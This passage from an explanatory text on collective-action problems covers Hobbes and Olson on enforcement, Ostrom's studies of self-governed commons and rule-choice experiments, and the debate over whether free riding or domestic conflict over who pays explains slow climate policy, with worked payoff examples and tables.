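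Hobbes tried to solve this problem with a conditional promise, in which each person gives up the right of self-government on condition that the others do the same. Olson considered a similar scheme, in which members pledge to pay only if nearly everyone else does. If the plan can go ahead without one of the pledges, each member hopes to be the one who doesn't pledge, and if it needs every pledge, each can hold out for a bribe. Hobbes's own reasoning also counts against the promise, because people make it before there is a power to enforce it, and on his account any reasonable suspicion would then make it void.

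He also allowed for rulers who take power by force, and conquest does solve the problem in a sense. A conqueror does not need contributions from the herders in advance, and has a private reason to fund the conquest, since he can make them pay afterwards. One rich herder could also fund a warden peacefully. A herder who owns half the cattle, and so gets half the benefit, would gain 500 from a warden and still benefit after paying the whole 200. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small, since the others get the warden free. However, a warden who depends on one rich herder for wages has a strong reason to let that herder graze too many cattle.

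The problem is milder for a fishing fleet inside a working state, because the state already collects taxes and can spend some of them on patrol boats, though the fleet still has to persuade it to do so. Governments have no authority above them that can tax them. Hobbes compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Whether states can create an authority over themselves has to be judged from the record of treaties.

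### Who restrains the warden?

The two herders make 20 between them with a warden and nothing without one. A warden who charged each of them 9 would keep 18 and leave them 1 each, which is still more than they would make on a bare field. Judged by the table of payoffs, appointing this warden is as justified as appointing an honest one.

This is why it matters whether the people being coerced have agreed to it. Herders who choose their warden can insist on low wages and a limit they both think is fair, and can dismiss a warden who cheats them. They have none of these powers if the warden is imposed on them. Hardin's formula covers only a warden the herders have chosen, and even then a majority may vote for limits that fall mostly on the minority.

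Hobbes reasoned that no law can bind a sovereign who can repeal any law, because "he that can bind can release". Mittiga notes that Hobbes accepted that such a ruler might persecute innocent people, and thought the risk worth taking to avoid war. Only a greater power could check the ruler, and a human body with that power would need a check in turn. In many passages Hobbes suggests that the greater power may be God alone.

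The need for an authority does not guarantee that it will be impartial either. The two herders have no customers, so a limit that suits them both harms nobody. Where producers do have customers, a limit can benefit the producers and harm the people who buy from them. A ministry with the power to limit the catch to preserve fish stocks can also use that power to raise the price of fish. Among Olson's first illustrations of government help with a collective-action problem are tariffs and price supports, which protect producers from competing with one another at their customers' expense.

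The argument also doesn't show that the ruler would be patient, because all its payoffs arrive at once. A ruler who might fall from power has a reason to take revenue sooner. If a ruler cares only about revenue while in office and expects a one-in-five chance of losing power each year, money next year is worth 80 per cent of money now, a discount rate of 25 per cent. In the example fishery where catching fish costs nothing, that ruler would keep 18,750 tonnes of fish in the sea, while a perfectly patient owner would keep 50,000.

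Lazar and Wallace argue that elections are the best answer to these dangers. Losers can wait for the next vote instead of fighting, and leaders have to hear about their failures. But voters can dismiss a ruler for setting a strict catch limit as well as for greed, so an elected authority tends to be about as patient as the people who elect it.

Mittiga would rather give legal power over climate policy to assemblies of citizens, ideally chosen by lot. Members would not face re-election, which would remove one cause of short-sightedness, though they would still be impatient themselves. He expects governments to hand over this power only if mass protest and civil disobedience force them to. Protest takes time and can end in arrest, but everyone would benefit if it succeeded, so each potential protester has a reason to stay at home and hope that others turn out.

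## The view that users can make and enforce their own limits

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who solved collective problems without the ruler that Hobbes and Hardin considered necessary. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) gathered cases of farmers, herders and fishers who limited their own use of a shared resource, watched one another and punished cheats themselves. In 2009 she became the first woman to win the Nobel prize in economics, largely for this work.

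Some of her cases are very old. In 1435, 84 irrigators near Valencia in Spain met at a monastery to write down who could draw water from two canals, how they would share the upkeep, and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Farmers there were still meeting for the same purposes when she wrote. In the Swiss village of Törbel, families farm private plots and share the summer pasture above them, which has stayed productive for centuries.

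Ostrom used these cases to challenge two schools of policy advice. One held that only a government could save a shared resource, and the other that only private owners could. Both assumed that an outsider would have to impose the change. She wanted to know why some groups of users manage to protect what they share while others go on ruining it.

The two herders and their payoffs come from the book's opening chapter, *Reflections on the commons*. Economists call their situation a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners whom a district attorney questions separately. The prisoners can't change the rules because they are in jail, but neighboring herders can talk, meet again next spring and agree on new ones.

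### How Alanya shares its fishing spots

About a hundred fishers worked the coastal waters of Alanya, in southern Turkey, when the ecologist Fikret Berkes studied them. In the early 1970s they had fought over the best spots, sometimes violently, and competing for those spots had raised their costs. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years trying out ways to share them. They arrived at this system:

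1. Each September the fishers list everyone in Alanya who has a fishing licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative.
2. They also list the usable fishing spots by name, spaced so that a net at one spot doesn't block the fish from the next.
3. Everyone draws lots for a starting spot.
4. From September to January, each boat moves one spot east every day. From January to May, it moves one spot west every day. The fish migrate along the coast and back over the same months, so every boat gets an equal chance at them.
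5. The fishers sign the list of spots and leave a copy with the mayor and the local police.

The police have little to do because anyone who sneaks off to a good spot will meet the fisher whose turn it is, who has good reason to be there early. The fishers settle the few disputes at the coffeehouse. An official could hardly have drawn up the list of spots without fishing there for a long time.

Enforcement in Alanya takes little effort, but the rotation only sets who fishes where, and doesn't cap the number of boats or the total catch. Ostrom therefore classed the system as fragile, since newcomers could use up the gains.

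That had already happened in Bodrum, 400 kilometres to the west. In the 1970s the Turkish government encouraged some fishers there to build trawlers, and rarely enforced its rule that trawlers stay three miles off the coast. The trawlers' early profits attracted more boats, until the fleet was spending more than it earned. Trawler crews, small-boat fishers, charter captains and others with different interests competed for the same fish. A cooperative tried to mediate but was gone by 1983.

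### A warden who makes mistakes

The herders' warden in the previous section saw everything. Ostrom asked what happens when the warden sometimes fines the wrong person. Suppose the fine is still 2, the warden fines an overgrazer with probability y, and the warden also fines a herder who held back with probability x. On average, overgrazing then costs 2y in fines and holding back costs 2x. Overgrazing brings in one unit more than holding back before fines, whatever the neighbour does, so holding back pays only if

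2y − 2x > 1, or y − x > ½

Ostrom's example is a warden who gets it right 70 per cent of the time, so that y is 0.7 and x is 0.3. The difference is only 0.4. From one herder's side, the average payoffs are:

| | The other holds back | The other overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **I hold back** | 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 | −1 − 0.6 = −1.6 |
| **I overgraze** | 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 | 0 − 1.4 = −1.4 |

Each herder does better by 0.2 if he overgrazes, whatever the other does, so the dilemma has returned. Both overgraze, and each ends up with −1.4 instead of the 0 he would have had without a warden. If the warden makes both kinds of mistake equally often, he has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to do any good.

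This result depends on keeping the fine at 2. If it rises to 3, a herder whose neighbour holds back gets 9.1 for doing the same and 8.9 for overgrazing, so both hold back again. A warden with poor information can therefore still prevent overgrazing by raising the fine, as long as he fines the guilty more often than the innocent. But each innocent herder then loses 0.9 a year on average, and herders who are repeatedly fined for things they did not do may stop accepting the warden. An outside authority with poor information can still work, but it costs more and sometimes does harm.

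In parts of Nepal, Thailand, Niger and India, governments made the mistake of taking over forests where villagers had limited their own cutting for generations. Some of the new agencies issued elaborate rules but couldn't hire enough foresters to enforce them, and paid the foresters so little that many took bribes. Forests that villagers had protected became open to anybody. In Nepal, villagers who felt they had lost their forests began to overuse them systematically. In 1978 Nepal's government began handing forests back, with encouraging results.

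In Ostrom's alternative, the herders hire an enforcer themselves. They agree on a limit and on how to split the enforcer's fee, and the contract takes effect only if both herders sign. The enforcer can punish only what they have agreed to forbid. The herders know how much grass the field grows and will report each other's cheating, so the enforcer needs no inspectors. If one enforcer charges too much, they can try another.

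The contract needs both herders' signatures, so neither can free ride on the other's payment. But a contract among a hundred herders would run into the same hold-outs as Olson's pledges.

### Neighbours who meet again

Two herders who expect to share the field for years may not need an enforcer. They play the same game every year, so each can hold back as long as the other does and, if the other ever overgrazes, overgraze every year from then on.

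Whether the plan works depends on how much the herders care about the future. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit that arrives next year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A herder who holds back every year gets

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

A herder who overgrazes gets 11 this year and 0 in every later year, because the neighbour stops holding back. Holding back is at least as good if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 11, which means δ ≥ 1/11.

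A discount factor of 1/11 corresponds to a discount rate of 1,000 per cent a year. At a rate of 40 per cent, the sole owner in the fishery example sold every fish when catching them cost nothing. These herders could be far more impatient than that owner and still look after their field. The threshold is low because a herder who cheats gains only one unit and then loses ten units a year. The grass in the game also recovers fully each spring, unlike a collapsed fish stock.

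The punishment doesn't have to last for ever either. If the herders started holding back again after a single bad season, a cheat would gain 1 now and lose 10 next year, which is enough to deter cheating whenever δ is at least 1/10.

But the herders have to expect to meet again for cooperation to last. If there is only one chance in twenty that the neighbour will be back next year, next year's cooperation is worth at most a twentieth of what it would be if his return were certain, and both do better by overgrazing now. Two trawlers from distant ports that happen to find the same shoal are in roughly the same position.

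Repeated play makes cooperation possible but not certain. If one herder overgrazes every year regardless, the other gains nothing by holding back, so both can go on overgrazing forever, each with a payoff of zero. Cooperation also requires that each herder can see what the other did. Among a hundred herders it may be impossible to tell who cheated, and a herder who responds by overgrazing hurts ninety-eight innocent people as well as the cheat.

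Ostrom also thought that real users were more forgiving than the users in these models. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone stole wood from the commons at night, and almost everyone knew it. Inspectors kept quiet because they pitied the thieves and expected the trouble to pass. The thieves tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived.

Ostrom explained this with "quasi-voluntary compliance", an idea the political scientist Margaret Levi had used for taxpayers. People choose to obey as long as they believe most others do too, and they believe it partly because cheats risk punishment.

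### What lasting arrangements have in common

Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted for generations and found that their rules differed greatly. She concluded that the rules worked partly because each set fitted its own place. The arrangements shared eight more general features, which she called design principles and described as "still quite speculative".

Two of them concern who may use the resource and how much they may take. The resource and the group of users must have clear boundaries, and the rules must suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute. Some Swiss villages let a family send only as many animals to the summer pasture as it can feed through the winter. This ties each family's share to the size of its farm, and neighbours can easily check it.

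The people who live under the rules should also be able to help change them. Valencia's farmers elect the official who runs their canal, and the official must own and farm land that the canal waters.

The next two principles deal with cheating. Monitors should be users or answer to the users, and penalties should start small and grow with repeated or serious offences. In the Japanese mountain villages that the political scientist Margaret McKean studied, young men patrolled the commons on horseback in pairs. An occasional intruder could settle the matter by giving them cash and sake. The village also kept whatever the intruder had cut and charged a fine for returning the tools and horse. The worst offenders could be banished. Ostrom argued that a small first penalty is enough to remind someone who usually obeys, while a heavy one may only make them resentful.

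These two principles are also her answer to the second-order problem, or at least to the part about the warden's wages. Watching is often a by-product of using the resource. An irrigator waiting for a turn at the water will notice if the previous farmer runs over time. Watchers also get benefits such as the sake, a good reputation, and knowledge of whether the others are obeying, which they need if they obey only as long as others do.

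Users also need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral door. The parties come without lawyers, and the elected heads of the canals decide on the spot. The head of the canal involved in the dispute takes no part in the decision.

Governments must at least tolerate the users' right to organise. In a Nova Scotian fishing village that the researcher Anthony Davis called Port Lameron Harbour, 99 fishers had divided up their waters by season and type of gear. Canada's federal officials treated the whole coast as open to anyone and wanted uniform rules for it, and Ostrom feared this would destroy a working system. The last principle is that large systems should be built in layers. Farmers on a side canal run that canal, and a wider body runs the main works that feed all the side canals.

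She scored fourteen cases or groups of cases against the principles. The six she judged robust met every principle that applied to them, and the five failures met at most three. This evidence is encouraging but weak. She had drawn the principles from most of the robust cases, so those cases were bound to fit, as she acknowledged. The failures are a better test, but there are only five, and she knew how each had turned out when she scored it.

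She had also picked the oldest arrangements because they had survived. If a thousand villages had adopted such rules in the fifteenth century and 990 had failed, the ten survivors would look the same. In her words, the cases show the "feasibility (but obviously not the likelihood)" of self-governance.

### Imposed rules and chosen rules

Historical cases also can't easily show whether people obey a rule *because* they made it. Villagers who agree on a rule may already trust one another, and might have obeyed an outsider's rule too. In an experiment, researchers can give different groups the same problem and vary who makes the rule.

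*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) takes its title from Hobbes's line that covenants without the sword are but words. In its experiments, groups of eight players repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, which paid less per token the more the group put in. When players had 25 tokens each and could neither talk to nor punish one another, they earned 21 per cent of the maximum possible return from the resource.

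When players could pay a fee to fine one another, but still couldn't talk, the figure rose to 37 per cent, or only 9 per cent after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that could talk once and then chose to adopt fines reached 93 per cent, or 90 per cent after costs. Hobbes was right that promises are stronger when they are enforced, but these players set up the enforcement themselves. However, some groups with the same opportunity decided against fines, so the groups that adopted them may have been more cooperative to begin with.

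For *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) ran a similar game in rural Colombia with 112 villagers who relied on nearby forests for wood. The villagers played in 14 groups of eight. In each round, they privately chose to spend between zero and eight months of the year collecting firewood. Collecting more earned the collector more but muddied everyone's water. The group earned the most if everyone chose one month, while purely selfish players would end up at six months and earn about a quarter as much.

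For the first eight to eleven rounds nobody could talk, and the villagers chose a little over four months on average. Then nine groups could talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still couldn't talk, but faced an official limit of one month. Each villager in these five groups had a one-in-sixteen chance of being inspected each round, and those inspected were fined 100 points for each month over the limit, so the expected fine for an extra month was only 6.25 points. The researchers chose weak enforcement because they thought it was typical for such villages. Even so, standard theory predicted that selfish players would cut back from six months to five and earn 73 per cent more.

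Under the limit, villagers dropped below two months in the first round and averaged 2.6 over the first three. As they learned how rarely inspections happened, they went back up to 4.1 by the last three rounds. They earned 366 points in those final rounds, compared with 403 in the last rounds before the limit. The groups that could talk went from 4.4 months to 3.5 and stayed there, and their earnings rose from 370 points to 471.

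Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the official limit had crowded out concern for the group, and that villagers who had been holding back for one another's sake began to treat cheating as a game against the inspector. By the end, four of the five groups were behaving almost exactly as selfish players would, but the fifth had become more cooperative.

The limit raised average earnings across all nine rounds from 377 points to 449, even though villagers drifted back towards cheating. But villagers got either the rule or a chance to talk, not both, so the experiment can't show how they would treat an outside rule that they had been able to discuss. It also provides little evidence about strict enforcement.

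Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, isolated the effect of choosing a rule in an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. The students played a prisoner's dilemma by computer in groups of four, each paired with a random member of their group every round. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40 each. If only one defected, that player got 60 and the other got 10. By the tenth round, only 7 per cent were cooperating.

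The students then voted on whether to cut the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 60 to 48, in effect a fine of 12. The computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes or ignore them and pick a rule itself, and it told the students which it had done. This allowed a comparison between students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, some because their group had voted for it and others because the computer had picked it. The table shows how many cooperated in the next round.

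| | Had voted for the fine | Had voted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Group voted the fine in | 82% | 41% |
| Computer imposed the fine | 58% | 42% |
| Group voted the fine down | 24% | 15% |
| Computer left the fine out | 24% | 4% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much more when their group had chosen it than when the computer imposed it, while opponents initially behaved the same either way. Whether votes counted was random, so the difference among supporters is good evidence that voting itself matters. But even the computer's fine raised cooperation among supporters from 24 to 58 per cent. Most of the benefit came from having a rule, and choosing the rule added more.

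Voting may work by making people more confident in one another. Even with the fine, a player earns more by cooperating only if the other player is at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate too. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, is consistent with this explanation. It confirmed the result using a different statistical method, but found no such effect in an experiment where people worked at a task and their pay didn't depend on other people's effort.

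### Where users cannot manage alone

Ostrom said that each resource she had studied lay inside one country and that between 50 and 15,000 people relied on it for much of their income. That description covers a lot of fishing, though not fleets on the high seas. She cited an estimate that small coastal fisheries employed 90 per cent of the world's fishers and supplied over half of the fish people ate. In *Reformulating the Commons*, she also accepted that the standard theory fits some disasters well, including the collapse of California's sardine fishery.

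Ostrom's cases from southern California show how size makes it harder for users to set and enforce their own limits. Around Los Angeles, people were pumping so much groundwater that the sea threatened to flood the basins. They formed associations, went to court to settle their shares, and set up special districts, and the system was still working decades later. In neighboring San Bernardino County, which is larger than each of nine US states, a single water agency hired one of the same lawyers and went to court over a whole desert region. The parties couldn't agree whether they shared one underground river or several basins, and pumping still exceeded supply when she wrote.

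Mobile users are a problem because a group can't protect a limit that newcomers can ignore. Fishers at Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, had an ingenious rotation for sharing their beach but could not enforce a rule against new entrants. They kept sharing the catch fairly, but among too many people, and their profits dwindled.

A group that governs itself well may still harm outsiders. A village can manage its own pasture well while polluting a river that another village drinks from. Ostrom left out pollution cases like this, as well as producers who could band together to raise prices. Her principles give a voice to the people who live under the rules, but future generations are outsiders too, and they cannot take part in the decisions.

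Self-governing users also often relied on a state to support the limits they had set. A Turkish law allowed Alanya's cooperative to make local arrangements, and the Los Angeles pumpers needed courts to make their shares binding.

### Many centres of decision

Unlike a Swiss pasture, the atmosphere has billions of users, most of whom will never meet, and nobody can keep anyone from using it.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) called for "polycentric" governance, in which many decision-making bodies of different sizes overlap and act partly on their own, instead of one body solving the whole problem. The Los Angeles basins are a small-scale example, where water companies, courts, local districts and the state each handle part of the job. In a paper for the World Bank the same year, she applied the idea to climate change, arguing that households, cities, regions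 and countries should all act without waiting for a global treaty.

One reason she gave is that cutting emissions often brings local benefits. If a city can run cleaner buses at a cost of 15 and its residents gain 20 from better air, it should buy the buses whatever other cities do. She also thought that many separate attempts would show what works, and that people would be more willing to make an effort if they could see others making one. Her village studies and experiments support that last point, though only for small groups.

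When a cut costs a city more than it returns locally, the city still has a reason to leave it to others. Mayors have little chance to watch mayors in other countries and no means of fining them.

Ostrom acknowledged that some places would benefit from others' emissions cuts without making their own, that factories might move to wherever the rules were weakest, and that people would claim credit for cuts they were going to make anyway. She thought these were reasons to improve local efforts, and that doing nothing until every government agreed would be worse. She did not oppose a global agreement, but she objected to relying on one alone because she doubted that people would keep to it without effort and trust at lower levels.

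## The view that the obstacle is conflict over who pays

Hobbes, Olson and Ostrom disagree about who should enforce a limit, but all three mostly have in mind users who would each be better off if everybody kept to it. Some political scientists think this doesn't fit climate change. A coal company would not be better off if the world stopped burning coal, so it has no reason to want a limit, even one that also binds its competitors. On this view, governments do too little because the people who would lose from climate policy keep defeating those who would gain, and these conflicts happen mostly within countries.

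The best-known case for this view is Aklin and Mildenberger's *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018, final version 2020). They ask what climate policy would look like if free riding explained it. Governments would raise or cut their efforts as others did, and without a treaty to restrain free riders, they would do very little.

Aklin and Mildenberger looked for both patterns in statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers, and found neither. They concluded that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, with or without a treaty that deals with free riding. They also cite *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013), which found little public enthusiasm in 26 countries for cutting emissions only if others do. Later surveys have had mixed results.

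Some well-known events fit their conclusion. In 2001 the United States, then the largest emitter, abandoned the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set binding targets for rich countries. The European Union still launched its emissions trading system in 2005. In 2017 the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement. It rejoined in 2021 and announced its departure again in 2025. Each reversal came just after a change of president, and nothing other countries did explains the timing.

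Aklin and Mildenberger instead attribute inaction to distributive conflict, a fight over who gains and who loses. Suppose a climate law would cost one coal company $100 million and bring ten million people $20 each. The law is worth passing because its gains are twice its losses. But the company would spend up to $100 million to stop it, while nobody else would spend more than $20 to save it, and most would leave the campaigning to others. Those citizens are free riding, as Olson described, but the company has a strong incentive to act because it would bear the whole loss itself.

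### Owners of things that could become worthless

Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, distinguish the two sides by what they own. Oil fields, cattle farms and car plants are "climate-forcing" assets, which lose value if governments cut emissions. Coastal property, fisheries and farms in dry areas are "climate-vulnerable" assets, which lose value if governments don't. The owners of each kind protect their own wealth by supporting policies that reduce the other group's.

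Valuable assets also give their owners political power, because the owners can pay lobbyists and politicians hesitate to damage a large employer. A country that closes some of its coal plants therefore weakens the coal lobby and makes the next law easier to pass.

Colgan and colleagues call the conflict "existential" when someone could completely lose something of central importance. Their example is Bełchatów, a Polish town whose power plants generate 20 per cent of the country's electricity. The company that runs the plants and the coal mine employs 8,000 people, and the other 52,000 or so residents depend on it indirectly. A miner there can accept the science, care about future generations and still oppose closing the mine.

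Patience may strengthen an oil company's opposition to climate laws. Oil that it will sell in thirty years is now worth 23 per cent of its future price at a discount rate of 5 per cent, but only 1.5 per cent at a rate of 15 per cent. A more patient owner therefore has more to lose from a law that keeps the oil in the ground. Blaming climate inaction on short-term thinking doesn't explain why oil companies plan so far ahead.

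The opponents of climate action are well organised. According to Colgan and colleagues, owners of fossil fuels faced little organised opposition until the mid-1990s and mainly cast doubt on climate science. As demands for action grew, the owners began to lobby harder. The five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, and American electric utilities have fought to cut what homeowners earn by selling solar power to the grid. By one estimate, meeting the 2°C goal could destroy $4 trillion of the fossil fuel industry's investments, about $20,000 for every dollar the five oil companies spend on this lobbying each year.

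Saudi Arabia has tried to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C goal. A free rider would want other countries to act on that report, since it would get a more stable climate without paying for it. But Saudi Arabia would lose if other countries acted, because they would buy less oil. Colgan and colleagues call this obstruction, and it is some of their best evidence because free riding cannot explain it.

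They expect the owners of vulnerable assets to fight back as the damage grows. In 2017 investors with $22 trillion in assets urged the G20 governments to keep supporting the Paris Agreement. In 2018 associations of California crab fishermen sued thirty fossil fuel companies over damage to their fisheries. An article in E-International Relations is sceptical that such owners will ever matter much. The Netherlands, much of which lies below sea level, has been lukewarm on climate change, and the Maldives has had little effect on the countries that emit most. These cases are a good reason to doubt the forecast, but they don't weaken the explanation of why policy has been so slow.

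Following this argument, Green (2025) proposes in *Existential Politics* to use international rules on tax, finance and trade to create more owners of green assets and constrain the owners of fossil ones. Her institutions would have to help one side win, unlike Hobbes's authority, which makes people keep a bargain they all want.

### Paying fleets to overfish

Fishing has a version of this conflict, in which governments subsidize overfishing. The fisheries economist Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated in 2019 that governments had spent $35.4 billion on fishing subsidies in 2018, including about $22.2 billion on fuel, new boats and other things that help fleets catch more.

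In Gordon's model of open access, such payments leave fewer fish in the sea. In the example fishery, a day's fishing costs the value of one tonne of fish, and boats keep coming until only 10,000 tonnes are left. If the government pays half the cost of each day, they keep coming until only 5,000 tonnes are left. The yearly catch falls from 3,600 tonnes to 1,900, while the time boats spend at sea rises from 3,600 days to 3,800. With the subsidy, fishers and taxpayers together spend the value of 3,800 tonnes of fish a year to land 1,900.

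Fishers make no lasting profit with or without the subsidy, because new boats join the fishery until no profit is left. But if the government ended the subsidy, each day at sea would cost the value of a tonne of fish and bring in half a tonne, so every boat would lose money until the stock recovered. Fishers therefore have good reason to fight to keep the subsidy.

A fishing lobby can explain why a country subsidizes a fleet that stays in home waters, but free riding between countries can't, because the country is paying to deplete its own fish. On the high seas, either could explain a subsidy, because it also helps the fleet take fish that foreign boats would have caught.

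### Free riders also act

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that Aklin and Mildenberger had tested predictions that the theory doesn't make. They pointed out that standard models of collective action don't imply that countries will match one another or that they will do nothing without a treaty. The absence of these patterns is therefore not evidence for or against free riding.

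A small model shows that they are right. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each unit of emissions that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. Each further unit is harder to cut, so cutting *a* units costs a country a²/2. A selfish country stops at one unit, because beyond that point further cuts cost it more than 1 per unit. It does this whatever the others do, because each unit it cuts is still worth 1 to it.

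The ten countries cut one unit each, 10 in total, and each ends up with 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If each cut ten units, every country would get 100 − 50 = 50. But a country that cut one unit while the other nine cut ten would get 91 − 0.5 = 90.5, so each is tempted to hold back. The countries in this model act without a treaty and don't respond to one another, yet they lose about four-fifths of what they could have had by free riding.

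Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in the same journal with *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. The complaint in the title is reasonable, because if free riding is compatible both with countries that match one another and with countries that ignore one another, neither pattern is evidence for it. They had acknowledged in their original paper that free riding and domestic conflict often predict the same observations. To choose between the two explanations, researchers need a prediction on which the explanations differ.

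### Does a country's size matter?

In the model above, a country with twice as many people would value each unit at 2, because twice as many of its own people would benefit. It would keep cutting until a unit cost 2. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, turned this into a test. If governments care only about their own residents, a country's carbon price, the charge it puts on each tonne of emissions, should be

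τ = P × b′(A)

where P is its population and b′(A) is what one more unit of cuts is worth to each person. Since b′(A) is the same everywhere in their model, carbon prices should be proportional to population. A government that cared about everyone in the world would set the same price however large its country was.

Schmidt and colleagues illustrate the test with three rich countries. The predicted carbon price in the United States is about 2.6 times Japan's and 33 times Sweden's. In 2020 the average prices were $0.73 a tonne in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden, the reverse of the predicted order. Across 195 countries they found no significant relationship between population and carbon price. They also found none among European countries alone, or after allowing for income, industry, reliance on fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

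This is fairly strong evidence that free riding isn't the main reason some countries do more than others, but weaker evidence that it doesn't matter. Carbon prices don't capture a lot of climate policy, particularly in the United States, which has relied more on subsidies and regulation. Free riding could also hold back every country while domestic politics determines which do the most.

Schmidt and colleagues also cite a survey in which experts from the UN climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change ranked opposition from special interest groups as the most important obstacle to policy, and free riding below most of the other options. An analysis they cite of more than 200 national and regional jurisdictions found that heavy use of fossil fuels was a key barrier to carbon pricing. Both results fit the domestic account, but the survey records opinions, and the second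 result could also fit the free-riding account, since a country that burns a lot of coal would pay more for its share of a global effort.

### Do countries do less when others do more?

Countries have been more likely to pass climate laws after other countries did, which is the opposite of what some models of free riding predict. Those models assume that the first cuts prevent the worst damage, so each further cut is worth less and a country should do less when others do more. *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) examined the climate laws that 199 countries and the European Union passed between 1990 and 2024. When the number of laws passed elsewhere doubled, a country was about 19 percentage points more likely to pass one of its own the next year. Melnick doesn't present the correlation as proof of cause, and cheaper solar panels or a big summit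 could have prompted everyone at once.

Melnick then used American elections as an outside shock. If countries relax when others make an effort, they should have passed more laws after Donald Trump won in 2016 and fewer after Joe Biden won in 2020. The likelihood that a country would pass a law in a given month fell slightly after Trump's win, which could easily be chance, and rose by about 7 percentage points after Biden's. But the comparison for Biden covers up to four years on either side of the 2020 election, a period that includes the 2021 Glasgow climate summit, for which many governments were preparing new pledges.

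Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from one another. A country that invests heavily in clean energy shows others that it expects the investment to pay off. Thomas Hale's *Catalytic Cooperation* makes the related argument that enough early movers can change what later movers want. If this is right, neither free riding nor domestic conflict fully explains how governments act.

Domestic conflict and free riding can also work together. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, starts with fossil fuel producers who lobby against policy or pass its costs on to consumers, and ends with countries failing to cooperate. Domestic fights may determine how much each government wants to do, and free riding may then reduce what it does. Complaints about free riders are also useful in the domestic fight. In *The Global Climate Movement's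 Real Elephant in the Room*, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, accuses negotiators of trying to put the burden on the United States while China's emissions surge. A politician who says this may sincerely object to the unfairness, or may just want to protect an oil refinery.

An authority that only punished free riding between countries would not resolve the domestic conflict over who pays. The most useful evidence would come from policies worth adopting for their domestic benefits alone, like Ostrom's example of cleaner buses. If a government rejects even these, other countries' behaviour is not the reason.

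### Three fair rules and three different answers

The common explanation of collective failure begins with the claim that people know what should be done. Suppose three countries together emit 100 units a year and agree, based on the same science, that they must cut 20. Country A industrialised first, B is industrialising now, and C has recently become rich. Three simple rules would each divide the cut differently.

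| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions now | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Share of past emissions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of combined income | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| **Cut if all cut by the same percentage** | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| **Cut in proportion to past emissions** | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| **Cut in proportion to income** | 7 | 3 | 10 |

People can argue for and against all three. Cutting by the same percentage requires the same relative change from everyone, but it lets heavy polluters keep their lead. Dividing by past emissions makes those who did most of the damage do most of the repair, as the herder with four cows wanted, but it holds people responsible for what their grandparents did. Dividing by income puts the burden where it hurts least, but it burdens C with a problem it barely caused.

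All three rules are also impartial. If A and B swapped their present emissions, histories and incomes, they would swap their cuts. An impartial authority could choose any of the three, so to decide between them it needs a view about what fairness requires, which is what the countries disagree about.

Voting doesn't settle the matter either. If each country votes for whichever rule costs it less, B and C choose past emissions over equal percentages, A and B choose income over past emissions, and A and C choose equal percentages over income. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide which rule wins.

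Averaging the three rules would only create a fourth. It would also encourage each country to propose extra rules, such as equal tonnes for everyone or equal emissions per person, to pull the average its way.

People in this situation know what should be done in total but don't know, or don't agree on, who should do it. The countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic have the same problem when they quarrel over their shares. Some of the disagreement surely comes from self-interest, since each country prefers the rule in the table that costs it least. An impartial authority would remove that bias, but philosophers with nothing at stake also disagree about these principles.

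### What an umpire could do

An outsider might still be useful without knowing the right answer, as long as the countries accepted its choice. Suppose each unit of cuts costs 1 and the full 20 units are worth 15 to each country. Even A, with the largest bill in the table, would come out 3 ahead. All three countries would prefer any of the rules to none, so they could agree in advance to accept an umpire's choice, or draw lots as Alanya's fishers do.

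Choosing a rule wouldn't end the free riding. Each unit a country cut would cost it 1 and bring it 0.75, so all three would still be tempted to cheat.

If the full cut were worth only 8 to each country, it would still be worth making, because the total benefit of 24 would exceed the cost of 20. But each rule would now give one country a reason to reject the deal. Compared with no deal, B would lose 2 under equal percentages, A would lose 4 under the past-emissions rule, and C would lose 2 under the income rule. Under equal percentages C would gain 4, so it could pay B 3, and then all three would gain.

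Researchers have found the same need for payments in more detailed models. *Competing firms, competing regulators* (2026) models climate rules for airlines in Europe and North America. In the model, North America has a reason to drop out of the best joint policy and benefit from Europe's cuts, unless Europe, which gains more, compensates it. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) simulates groups of cooperating countries as the world approaches a climate tipping point. In the simulations, groups that share their gains according to how much each member adds to the total are larger and last longer than groups without such payments.

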